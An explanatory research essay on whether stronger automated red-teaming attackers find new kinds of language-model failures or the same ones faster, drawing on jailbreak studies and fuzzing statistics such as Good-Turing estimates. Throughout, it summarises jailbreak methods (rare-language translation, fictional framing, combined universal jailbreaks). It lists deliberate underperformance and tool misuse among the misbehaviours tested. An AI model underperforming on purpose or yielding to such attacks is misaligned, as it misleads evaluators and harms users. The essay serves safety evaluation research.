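# Do stronger automated red-teamers find new kinds of failures, or the same ones faster?

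## What automated red-teaming measures, and how speed differs from variety

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma et al., 2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, uses the definition of AI red-teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which calls it "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The system tested is usually a language model (a program that generates text) or a product built around one. A failure might be an offensive reply, a leak of private data or help with a crime.

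In automated red-teaming, one AI system attacks another. Stronger attackers tend to break their targets more often. This may be because they find the same failures as a weaker attacker but sooner, or because they find failures that the weaker attacker would miss. The difference matters to a developer who has tested a system with a weak attacker, found nothing, and must decide whether to release it. A longer test with the same attacker would be enough if stronger attackers are only faster, but not if they find new kinds of failures, which the weak attacker would not find in any realistic amount of testing.

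### From hand-written attacks to a loop of models

Early red-teaming of language models relied on people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 human-written attacks. But people are expensive, and they overlook things. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and withdrew it after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

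In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the Tay case to argue for automation. In their method, an attacker writes test inputs, the target replies, and a judge decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions, and the judge was a smaller version trained to recognise offensive text. The attacker wrote half a million questions with no examples to copy. About 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures.

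The researchers then strengthened the attacker with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The best-trained version drew an offensive reply with over 40% of its test cases, more than ten times the original attacker's rate. But 78% of those test cases contained the same word, because the attacker had mostly settled on a single successful pattern of question (an instance of mode collapse).

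In many later systems, the attacker receives the judge's verdict, revises its attack and tries again, which makes the attack adaptive. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle of generation, judgement and revision as the common framework behind a family of tools. The judge may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a language model with written instructions, or a person.

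### Five things a stronger attacker might improve

Time to first break is the number of attempts, hours or dollars that an attacker spends before its first success. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report it in dollars. They combined publicly known attack techniques at random to search for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one dangerous subject area. Finding one cost about $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models has only a lower bound.

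Attack success rate is the share of test cases or attempts in which the attacker succeeds. Like time to first break, it describes speed. Reach describes variety, and is the set of kinds of failure that the attacker can find within a realistic budget. Failures are of the same kind if they share an underlying weakness, so that one repair would remove them all.

A claim of novelty means little unless it names the reference set, such as earlier tests or published attacks. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from their chatbot. Of these, 37 did not occur in an existing collection of human-written attacks and the chatbot replies to them. Those 37 were new relative to that collection, but they might still have come from weaknesses that the human attackers had already exposed.

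Severity is the harm a failure could do in use. It varies independently of the other four. For example, an attacker may quickly find a thousand trivial failures, or take a long time to find one catastrophic failure.

An attacker's speed does not determine how many different weaknesses it finds. Suppose a target has five separate weaknesses, and attackers A and B each succeed in 200 of 1,000 attempts. Both can expect a first success after about five attempts. All of A's successes exploit one weakness, while B's are spread evenly across all five. If the developer repairs the weakness that A exploited, A's success rate drops from 20% to zero, but B's drops only to 16%. Now suppose that, before the repair, attacker C succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts through the same weakness as A. C usually breaks the target by its second attempt, but the developer learns of no weakness that A had not already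 shown.

### What a success rate counts

Most published comparisons of attackers rely on attack success rates, but researchers use that term for different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate is usually the share of goals met, where a goal is one forbidden request, rather than the share of attacks that worked. Allowing more tries per goal therefore raises the rate even if the attack stays the same. In an earlier study they examine, one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had kept the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had received only one.

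The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests for each model. One attack translated the requests into less widely spoken languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 request-model pairs when the judge looked only for stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. The researchers read the 50 final replies selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor gives harmful help.

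A judge's errors can also make two systems that fail equally often appear to fail at different rates. Let α be the true share of responses that are failures, t the share of true failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The average reported rate is then tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags for the first system and does the reverse for the second. Comparisons between two attackers can be distorted in the same way. Attacks that confuse a target into rambling or making things up may produce more false alarms than attacks in plain language, and an attacker trained to satisfy a particular judge is rewarded for exploiting that judge's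 mistakes.

### Where an attacker's strength comes from

"Stronger" can mean at least four things, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect speed and variety alike.

An attacker may run on a more capable base model. Researchers often express this as a capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target, usually measured by benchmark scores. A more capable model may know techniques, languages and software details that a smaller one does not, so it could plausibly find kinds of failures that the smaller one would miss. But an attacker does not need a more capable model to succeed, as Perez and colleagues found that smaller attackers also worked against their chatbot.

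Training can also make an attacker stronger. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack on a list of stated goals. Its attack success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on those goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on goals held out from training. Different judges produced the two pairs of figures, so comparisons within each pair are safer than comparisons across them. Even so, most of the gain seems to have been on goals similar to those the attacker had practised. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions.

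A larger budget also looks like strength. If each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though no single attempt has become more effective. Repeated attempts can rival technically sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods scored 88% on the same model, though under a somewhat different judge.

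Unequal budgets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that rewrites requests step by step had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than an attack that uses a fixed fictional scenario. When both attacks were allowed at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

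Finally, an attacker may have better access to the target. With closed-box access it can only send inputs and read outputs, but with open-box access it can also inspect the target's internal parameters and calculate which changes to an input would make the target more likely to comply. Purpura and colleagues note that this calculation tends to produce meaningless strings, which an attacker writing ordinary prose is unlikely to find. Access can therefore change which attacks are possible, even if the attacker's general ability stays the same. These attacks do not necessarily matter more in practice, because filters that look for improbable text commonly block them.

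### What counts as one kind of failure

Reach is the number of different kinds of failure found, so evaluators have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. They can count kinds at three levels. An attack strategy is the attacker's general approach, such as wrapping a request in fiction or claiming official authority. The observed misbehaviour is what the target does in response, such as revealing a password. The underlying weakness is whatever in the target allows the misbehaviour, such as a filter that recognises dangerous requests only in English.

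Counts of strategies, weaknesses and misbehaviours differ because a dozen strategies may exploit one weakness, and one weakness may produce several misbehaviours. *ASPIRE* (2026), which concerns AI agents that read outside material such as emails, counts confirmed vulnerabilities separately by consequence, by attack method, and by where the attacker's text entered. An attacker could score well on one of these counts and badly on another.

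Counts of attacks are the easiest measure to inflate. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, which can be validly combined into more than a hundred million variants. Random search tried 1,000 variants and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts, who chose the combinations by hand, were much faster, finding 385 and 231 with only 500 variants. But the two approaches tended to do well and badly on the same combinations of model and subject area. Across ten such combinations, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that expertise improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, but did not uncover different ones.

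That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Two searches can both succeed in a subject area such as chemistry by exploiting different weaknesses in the target. Both searches also used the same 67 building blocks, so neither could have found a failure that required something else. The result does show that an attacker can produce several times as many successful attacks while their distribution across subject areas hardly changes.

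Software testing has a stricter way to count failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) defines a distinct bug by the repair that removes it, so two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal repair stops both crashes. The researchers applied this definition to fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. They used two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, to collect 57,142 crashing inputs for an old version of a utility called *cxxfilt*. Developers had since repaired most of its bugs, so the researchers ran every crashing input on each of 812 later versions to see which change had stopped which crash. They inspected these changes by hand and split the one that combined several repairs. Nine repairs accounted for all but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs.

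The automatic methods in common use gave very different totals.

| How the crashes are grouped | Apparent number of bugs |
|---|---|
| By which parts of the code ran before the crash | 57,044 |
| By the last three function calls in progress | 595 |
| By the repair that stops the crash | 9 |

Grouping by code coverage thus overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than six thousand, and grouping by function calls overstated it by a factor of 66. About 16% of the function-call groups also contained crashes from more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had no group of its own, so an analyst who kept one crash per group could have missed it. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for testing the built-in software of devices, describes the same errors of splitting one bug into several and merging distinct bugs in newer settings.

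Miscounting also distorts comparisons between attackers. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce (p = 10⁻¹⁰). The gap in actual bugs per run was small and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). Rare bugs add to the distortion. One of the nine bugs accounted for 31,103 crashing inputs and another for only two, so a single additional crash may carry more information than the previous thousand.

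The repair test is harder to apply to a language model. Retraining a model to repair a failure changes its behaviour on countless inputs at once, and may only make the failure rarer. The model's replies also vary between attempts, so a failure that does not recur may not have been fixed. Causes are hard to name in ordinary software too. *RedCoder* (2025), which tests models that write code, relies on a public catalogue of more than 900 types of software weakness, arranged at four levels of generality. One vulnerability can match several entries, and MITRE, which runs the catalogue, acknowledges that tracing a vulnerability to its exact root cause is an unsolved problem. For its main results, *RedCoder* counts any detected weakness as a success, whatever its type.

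### Substitutes for counting by cause

Because repairs are slow and uncertain, researchers mostly measure variety in easier ways. A common method uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers use the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of attacks as a measure of how varied the attacks are.

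Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker in three separate runs and tracked this distance. For each harmful request b, let d_b be the average distance between the attacks written for that request. The measure of retained diversity is

(sum of d_b for the trained attacker) / (sum of d_b for the untrained attacker),

so a value of 1 means that training has cost no variety. By the end the three runs stood at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the share of requests that the attacker broke at its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

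Part of the loss may be an artefact of length. Longer attacks have embeddings that lie closer together even before training, and in two of the runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. Embeddings can also overstate variety, because two paraphrases of one template may lie far enough apart to count as different attacks, although any defence against the template would stop both. Distances between embeddings also measure differences in the attacker's wording, which is at best an indirect sign of what is wrong with the target.

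Another approach is to list categories of failure and count how many an attacker finds failures in. This is easy to explain and audit, but it misses failures outside the list, and one category may contain many weaknesses or none unique to it. A single weakness can also cause failures in several categories. Many of the jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues' experts assembled worked in three or more of the five subject areas, so a count by area would have included each of those jailbreaks at least three times.

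A plain count of categories also ignores how successes are spread among them. *ASPIRE* therefore uses the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories:

1 − Σ p_k²,

where p_k is the share of successes in category k. If each weakness in the earlier example has its own category, attacker A scores 0 and attacker B scores 0.8. The index gives little weight to rare finds, however. Had B's 200 successes fallen 196 on one weakness and one on each of the other four, its score would have been about 0.04, barely above A's, although it would still have found five weaknesses to A's one. For judging whether a search is stuck in a rut, the low score is fair. For judging reach, it hides the finds that matter most.

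Another approach is to check whether different versions of an attack succeed on the same test requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. If two versions each have a 40% success rate, their union coverage is 40% when they succeed on the same requests and 80% when they share none. Union coverage reflects this overlap, which a single success rate can't, but it still counts requests, not weaknesses. Two versions that succeed on different requests may be exploiting the same weakness and differ only by luck.

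Automatic grouping is meant to find categories in the data instead of fixing them beforehand. A language model can read the successful attacks and group similar ones, or a statistical method can cluster their embeddings. Perez and colleagues sorted their 18,444 failures into 100 clusters, some of which made sense on inspection, such as questions that invite the chatbot to accept an unethical premise. But they chose the number 100 in advance, so it doesn't show how many kinds of failure there were.

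Automatic labels have a similar problem. Tava compared the embedding of each successful attack with the embeddings of seven short strategy descriptions and gave the attack the label of the nearest one. The share of successes labelled as hypothetical framing rose from 14% early in training to 63% at the end, which is consistent with the attacker narrowing. But an attack that combined several strategies still received only one label, and no person checked the labels. The labels also came from the same embedding model as the distances, so the two measures are likely to miss the same things. Finally, the labels describe what the attacker did, so two different weaknesses exploited by the same strategy would get the same label.

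### Six metrics in one study

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use several of these measures side by side. Their attacker searched for failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, across six categories of misbehaviour, among them leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. They report:

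- discovery rate, the number of unique validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time
- coverage, the number of the six categories in which the attacker found something
- severity, from a weighted score in which potential harm counts for 40%, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility for 20% each
- false positive rate, which experts estimate by auditing a sample
- reproducibility, the share of findings that recur in independent trials
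- novelty, the distance from the prompts that started the search and from public benchmarks

Discovery rate measures speed, and does so better than a bare success rate because it is intended to exclude repeats. Coverage and novelty measure variety. The false positive rate and reproducibility concern the quality of the evidence. None of the six metrics groups findings by the repair that would remove them.

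With equal query budgets, the full system found 47 validated vulnerabilities, AdvPrompter (an earlier automated attacker) found 23, a set of known templates found 18, and three human experts found 12. But the full system, AdvPrompter and the templates all found at least one failure in each of the six categories. The 24 more vulnerabilities that the full system found than AdvPrompter could be new kinds of failure or more instances of kinds AdvPrompter also found, and we can't determine which from the count by category.

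Wei and colleagues also removed the requirements that kept the search varied, one at a time, and changed how many prompts it could use.

| Version of the search | Vulnerabilities | Categories covered | Novel patterns | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 1,000 prompts | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 | 0.78 |
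| Up to 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 0.82 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 | 0.83 |

Without the coverage requirement, the search still found 44 vulnerabilities and its diversity score hardly changed, but all 44 fell into two of the six categories. Anyone looking only at the total and the diversity score would have missed this. Raising the budget, by contrast, mostly produced more vulnerabilities of the same kinds in this one study of one target. Doubling the cap added two vulnerabilities and no novel patterns, and removing it added five vulnerabilities and one novel pattern.

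## What probability theory predicts about finding new failures

Doubling the prompt limit in Wei and colleagues' experiment added two vulnerabilities and no novel patterns. A simple probability model explains why extra effort often finds so few new kinds of failure, and why counting the kinds an attacker finds isn't enough to determine whether it finds the same ones faster than a rival or finds different ones.

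### The discovery formula

Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a fixed chance p_i of producing a failure of kind i. These chances depend on the attacker as well as the target, so two attackers facing the same target will usually have different ones. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker's chance of finding kind i at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding these chances over all kinds gives D(n), the expected number of kinds found in n attempts:

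D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses this formula to model fuzzers. It compares the search to drawing coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, and counting the colours seen so far.

The curve of D(n) flattens as n grows. One more attempt is expected to add

D(n + 1) − D(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

new kinds, and every term in this sum shrinks as n rises. Common kinds supply most of the early discoveries, but the attacker soon finds them all, and only rare kinds are left to discover.

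How the curve flattens depends on how much the kinds of failure differ in their chance of being found. If all kinds are equally likely, the attacker finds most of them within a fairly narrow range of effort and then runs out of new ones. If the chances span many orders of magnitude, discoveries never quite stop, but each takes several times as much effort as the one before. Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 kinds of discovery, whose chances of being found within the starting budget ranged from near-certain to about one in four billion. Each doubling of effort added roughly the same number of new kinds. They measured a similar pattern in real fuzzing campaigns.

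### Equal counts, different discoveries

Suppose the first kind of failure has a chance of 1 in 10 per attempt, the second 1 in 100, the third 1 in 1,000 and so on, so that p_i = 10^−i. An attacker that makes 1,000 attempts will find about 2.74 kinds on average. With 10,000 attempts it will find about 3.74, and each further tenfold increase adds about one more.

If the effort stays at 1,000 attempts but the attacker's chance of hitting the fifth kind rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected number of kinds found is about 3.73.

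| Kind of failure | Original attacker, 1,000 attempts | Original attacker, 10,000 attempts | Changed attacker, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Second | over 99.9% | almost 100% | over 99.9% |
| Third | 63% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Fourth | 9.5% | 63% | 9.5% |
| Fifth | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Expected number of kinds, including rarer ones | 2.74 | 3.74 | 3.73 |

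The totals are nearly equal, but the developer learns about different failures. Extra effort mostly helps the original attacker find the third and fourth kinds, which it was already next most likely to find. The changed attacker almost always finds the fifth kind but usually still misses the fourth. The original attacker would need about a million attempts to find the fifth kind as reliably.

Attack success rates do little to show whether an attacker finds new kinds of failures or the same ones faster. If each attempt can produce at most one kind of failure, the original attacker succeeds in 11.1% of attempts at either budget, and the changed attacker succeeds in 12.1%.

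To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to record which kinds of failure each attacker finds, and should also give the weaker attacker more attempts. If the stronger attacker is only ten times faster, the weaker one should find the same kinds about as often with ten times as many attempts. In the example, the changed attacker finds the fifth kind about ten times in 1,000 attempts. The original attacker would find it 0.1 times on average in 10,000 attempts, a difference that speed can't easily explain.

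### Three ways to be stronger

In this model, an attacker can become stronger by making attempts faster, by becoming more likely to find rare kinds of failure on each attempt, or by becoming able to find kinds it previously could not.

An attacker that works c times faster makes cn attempts in the time that a slower one makes n, so it needs 1/c of the time to find the same expected number of kinds of failures. It will also have found more kinds by any fixed deadline, but the slower attacker would eventually find them too, and the two tend to find them in the same order.

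A different search method can find a rare failure in far fewer attempts. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software engineering research, Böhme gave the example of a small program that crashes only if its four-character input is "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that picks all four at random needs about 4 billion attempts on average. Another fuzzer changes one character at a time and saves any input that gets a step further into the program. It needs about 1,000 attempts to get the first character right. The next three take about 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, because the fuzzer must also pick the right input from a growing collection of saved inputs. The total is about 10,000 attempts.

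Speed can sometimes make up for a poor method. Böhme's computer ran the 4 billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds. A tool that analysed the program's logic would need only about three attempts, but it would be slower than random guessing if each attempt took much more than two seconds.

However, speed can't help an attacker find a failure it has no chance of producing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a fuzzer that generates only valid files and so will never trigger a bug that requires an invalid one. Similarly, an attacker limited to one message can't expose a weakness that appears only in long conversations.

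No realistic test can distinguish a tiny chance of hitting some kind of failure from no chance at all. If the chance is one in a billion per attempt, a million attempts will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. They would always miss it if the chance were zero, so a miss barely favours either explanation. A larger budget can rule out a chance of one in a billion, but not one in a trillion.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. They examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, totalling more than a century of processor time. For 31 of the programs, code coverage showed no sign of levelling off on a logarithmic time scale. A week of testing therefore wasn't enough to distinguish code the fuzzers would never reach from code they hadn't reached yet.

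Knowing how an attacker works can sometimes show whether it cannot find a failure or is only very unlikely to. For example, an attacker with a fixed limit on message length cannot find a failure that requires a longer message. An attacker that is itself a language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, so it has some chance, however small, of writing almost any text. If it has no chance of finding a failure, the reason is more likely to be the test's rules, such as a ban on images or a fixed menu of techniques. The distinction matters to developers because more attempts might eventually expose a very unlikely failure, but exposing an impossible one requires changing the attacker or the rules.

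### Testing as species discovery

Nobody knows the chances p_i in a real test, so the discovery formula can't be applied directly. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a limited number of insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme's STADS, short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", applies their methods to software. Each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour an input can trigger to a species.

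STADS separates a fuzzer's effectiveness (the number of species it could ever find) from its efficiency (the number it finds per input). A stronger attacker might improve either. Researchers can measure efficiency directly, but must infer effectiveness from what the fuzzer has found so far.

Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample provide almost all the information about the undiscovered ones. A species that turns up thousands of times is little evidence of what else is left to find, but if many species have turned up only once, the search has probably missed others of similar rarity by chance.

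The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n attempts, then

chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and produces 120 failures of nine kinds, three of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the attacker can expect to need about 333 more attempts to find one. If 30 kinds had occurred only once, the estimate would be 3%, or a new kind about every 33 attempts.

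The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

The derivation starts from the discovery formula, which *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states as an exact identity. In n + 1 attempts, kind i occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1) p_i (1 − p_i)^n. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n, which is also the expected number of new kinds from the next attempt after n. If each attempt can produce at most one kind, this is the average chance that the next attempt finds a new kind. Using n attempts instead of n + 1 makes little difference in a long test.

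Böhme applied the Good-Turing estimate to a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL against an image-processing library, counting each path an input takes through the code as a species. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide to how soon AFL would find another path. At 12 hours AFL had gone 18 minutes without a new path, although the estimate implied one about every minute and a half. At 24 hours it had found one 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied a wait of 15 minutes.

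### What the estimate leaves open

Many kinds of failure can remain undiscovered even when the chance of finding a new one is low. A 0.3% chance could come from one undiscovered kind with a probability of 3 in 1,000, or from 3,000 kinds with a probability of one in a million each. Liyanage and colleagues explain that the statistician Anne Chao therefore argued for estimating only a lower bound on the total number of kinds. Her bound adds about f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

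Even this bound can be unreliable. After 12 hours of Böhme's AFL run, the bound implied about 1,400 undiscovered paths, but AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week. After 24 hours, it implied that AFL had found 98% of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. On programs whose true limit was unknown, Liyanage and colleagues saw similar "false peaks" with every estimator they tried, and the fuzzers went on to exceed the predicted maximum.

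Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extend. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the Good-Toulmin estimator, a standard way to predict how many new species further sampling will find, works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that. A test of 1,000 attempts may therefore support a forecast for 2,000 attempts, but not for the 10,000 that an attacker ten times faster would make in the same time.

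Red-teaming tests are also usually much smaller than fuzzing campaigns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz on the accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n), with probability at least 1 − γ.

For 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence, the worst-case limit on the error is about 16 percentage points. Typical errors are much smaller, but an estimate of 0.3% based on three kinds could easily have been 0.1% or 0.6% if the attacker's luck had been slightly different.

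### When the attacker learns

The discovery formula and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that attempts are independent and that the chances p_i stay the same. Neither is true of an adaptive attack. In the "bad!" example, the fuzzer that saves its progress starts with almost no chance of causing the crash, but once it has the first three characters right, its chance is about 1 in 4,000 per attempt, so an estimate based on its early attempts would be far too low.

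Something similar happened in Böhme's AFL run. After almost six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off near 3,000, then suddenly climbed. Böhme argued in 2018 that such distortions fade as discoveries become rarer, and he found the estimates reasonably accurate for AFL. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from feedback. An engineer who relied on them might need to run a test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

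Researchers have not yet found a dependable correction. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators meant for fuzzers that learn on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low for every program. The other two, including their own, were too high by average factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates are safer, but a developer relying on them could keep testing long after it had stopped being useful.

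One way to measure the effect of learning is to run the same fuzzer with and without feedback and compare the rates of discovery. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to do this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a study design published before the results. They want to know whether estimates of the total number of species become reliable once the number seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They caution that the effect of learning may not fade steadily during a run and could even grow again.

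Training a language-model attacker can also distort the estimate through mode collapse. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts, always through the same weakness. No kind has occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That may be accurate for this attacker, which has stopped exploring, but another attacker might find a new weakness almost immediately.

An attacker designed never to repeat itself causes the opposite problem. If it finds ten kinds of failure in 1,000 attempts and then avoids them, each will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate will be 1% even if there is nothing left to find. Böhme excludes fuzzers of this type from STADS because they cannot produce a species again after finding it.

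### When the kinds are uncertain

The estimate also requires a rule for deciding which failures are the same kind, and a different rule can give a completely different answer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies f₁/n to text written by language models and groups outputs that share enough words. Paraphrases can end up in separate groups, which raises the number of groups seen only once, so the paper reports its results as upper bounds on novelty.

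The *cxxfilt* crashes described earlier are an extreme case. Grouping them by code coverage put almost every crashing input in its own group, so f₁/n among those inputs would be over 99%. Grouping them by the repair that fixed them would bring it below 1%. The first figure would suggest that many bugs were still undiscovered and the second that almost none were, though neither is a real forecast because both ignore inputs that caused no crash.

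There is no agreed list of the kinds of attack on language models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts published attacks into five categories, each of which must require a different defence. This criterion is close to the repair test for software bugs. But the paper describes its categories as "design choices, not natural kinds" and says that other groupings would change its figures.

A single attempt may also reveal several new kinds of failure at once. Lee and Böhme imagine a program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used section of code and covers about a thousand new elements. The number of elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They recommend counting the attempts that contain at least one element seen exactly once, which gives 3 out of 100. A red-teamer could do the same when one long conversation exposes several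 new weaknesses.

Finally, the judge may put a failure in the wrong group or see one where there is none. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee. Even a few false alarms can badly inflate the Good-Turing estimate, because each may look like a new kind of failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, three false alarms that each looked new would double the estimated chance of finding something new.

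## What fuzzing campaigns and AI bug-finding show

Software testing is a good place to check these predictions, because researchers can run one fuzzer for months and compare its finds with those of other tools. Most of the evidence comes from coverage-guided fuzzers, which track the parts of a program that each input runs. An engineer supplies some starting inputs and a harness, a short piece of code that passes inputs to the program. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

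1. It picks a saved input, such as an image file, and changes it at random, for example by flipping a few bits.
2. It runs the program on the new input and notes which sections of code ran.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it usually discards the input.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer records the input that caused the crash.

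Many memory errors do not crash a program by themselves, so engineers often add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it uses memory incorrectly.

The third step lets a fuzzer build on partial progress, as in the earlier "bad!" example, but only when a nearly correct input runs new code. If a bug depends on a rare value in code that ordinary inputs already run, nearly correct inputs run nothing new, so the fuzzer discards them.

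### More machines for the same fuzzer

Böhme and Falk measured what extra computing power adds to fuzzing, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and repeated each run four times. They also ran it 20 times on each of 25 programs from a Google test suite, all with known vulnerabilities. They ran another fuzzer, AFL, ten times on each of six large programs, for four days in most cases and 90 days in one.

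Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. LibFuzzer crashed 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs in almost six hours on one machine, and the same number in less than a minute on 512 machines. But each doubling added only roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed to find one more grew exponentially.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was then fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding bugs, switches to 100 times as many machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, would then find at most five more critical bugs in a month.

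The researchers simulated running hundreds of machines at once by dividing the times recorded in their single-machine runs by the number of machines, so six hours on one machine became 42 seconds on 512. This method guarantees the result about speed, but the result about new bugs depends on how quickly discoveries became less frequent in the real runs.

The method also assumes that every machine instantly shares its useful inputs with all the others. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing scaled little better than 32 fuzzers with no feedback, so real clusters would probably do worse than the estimates.

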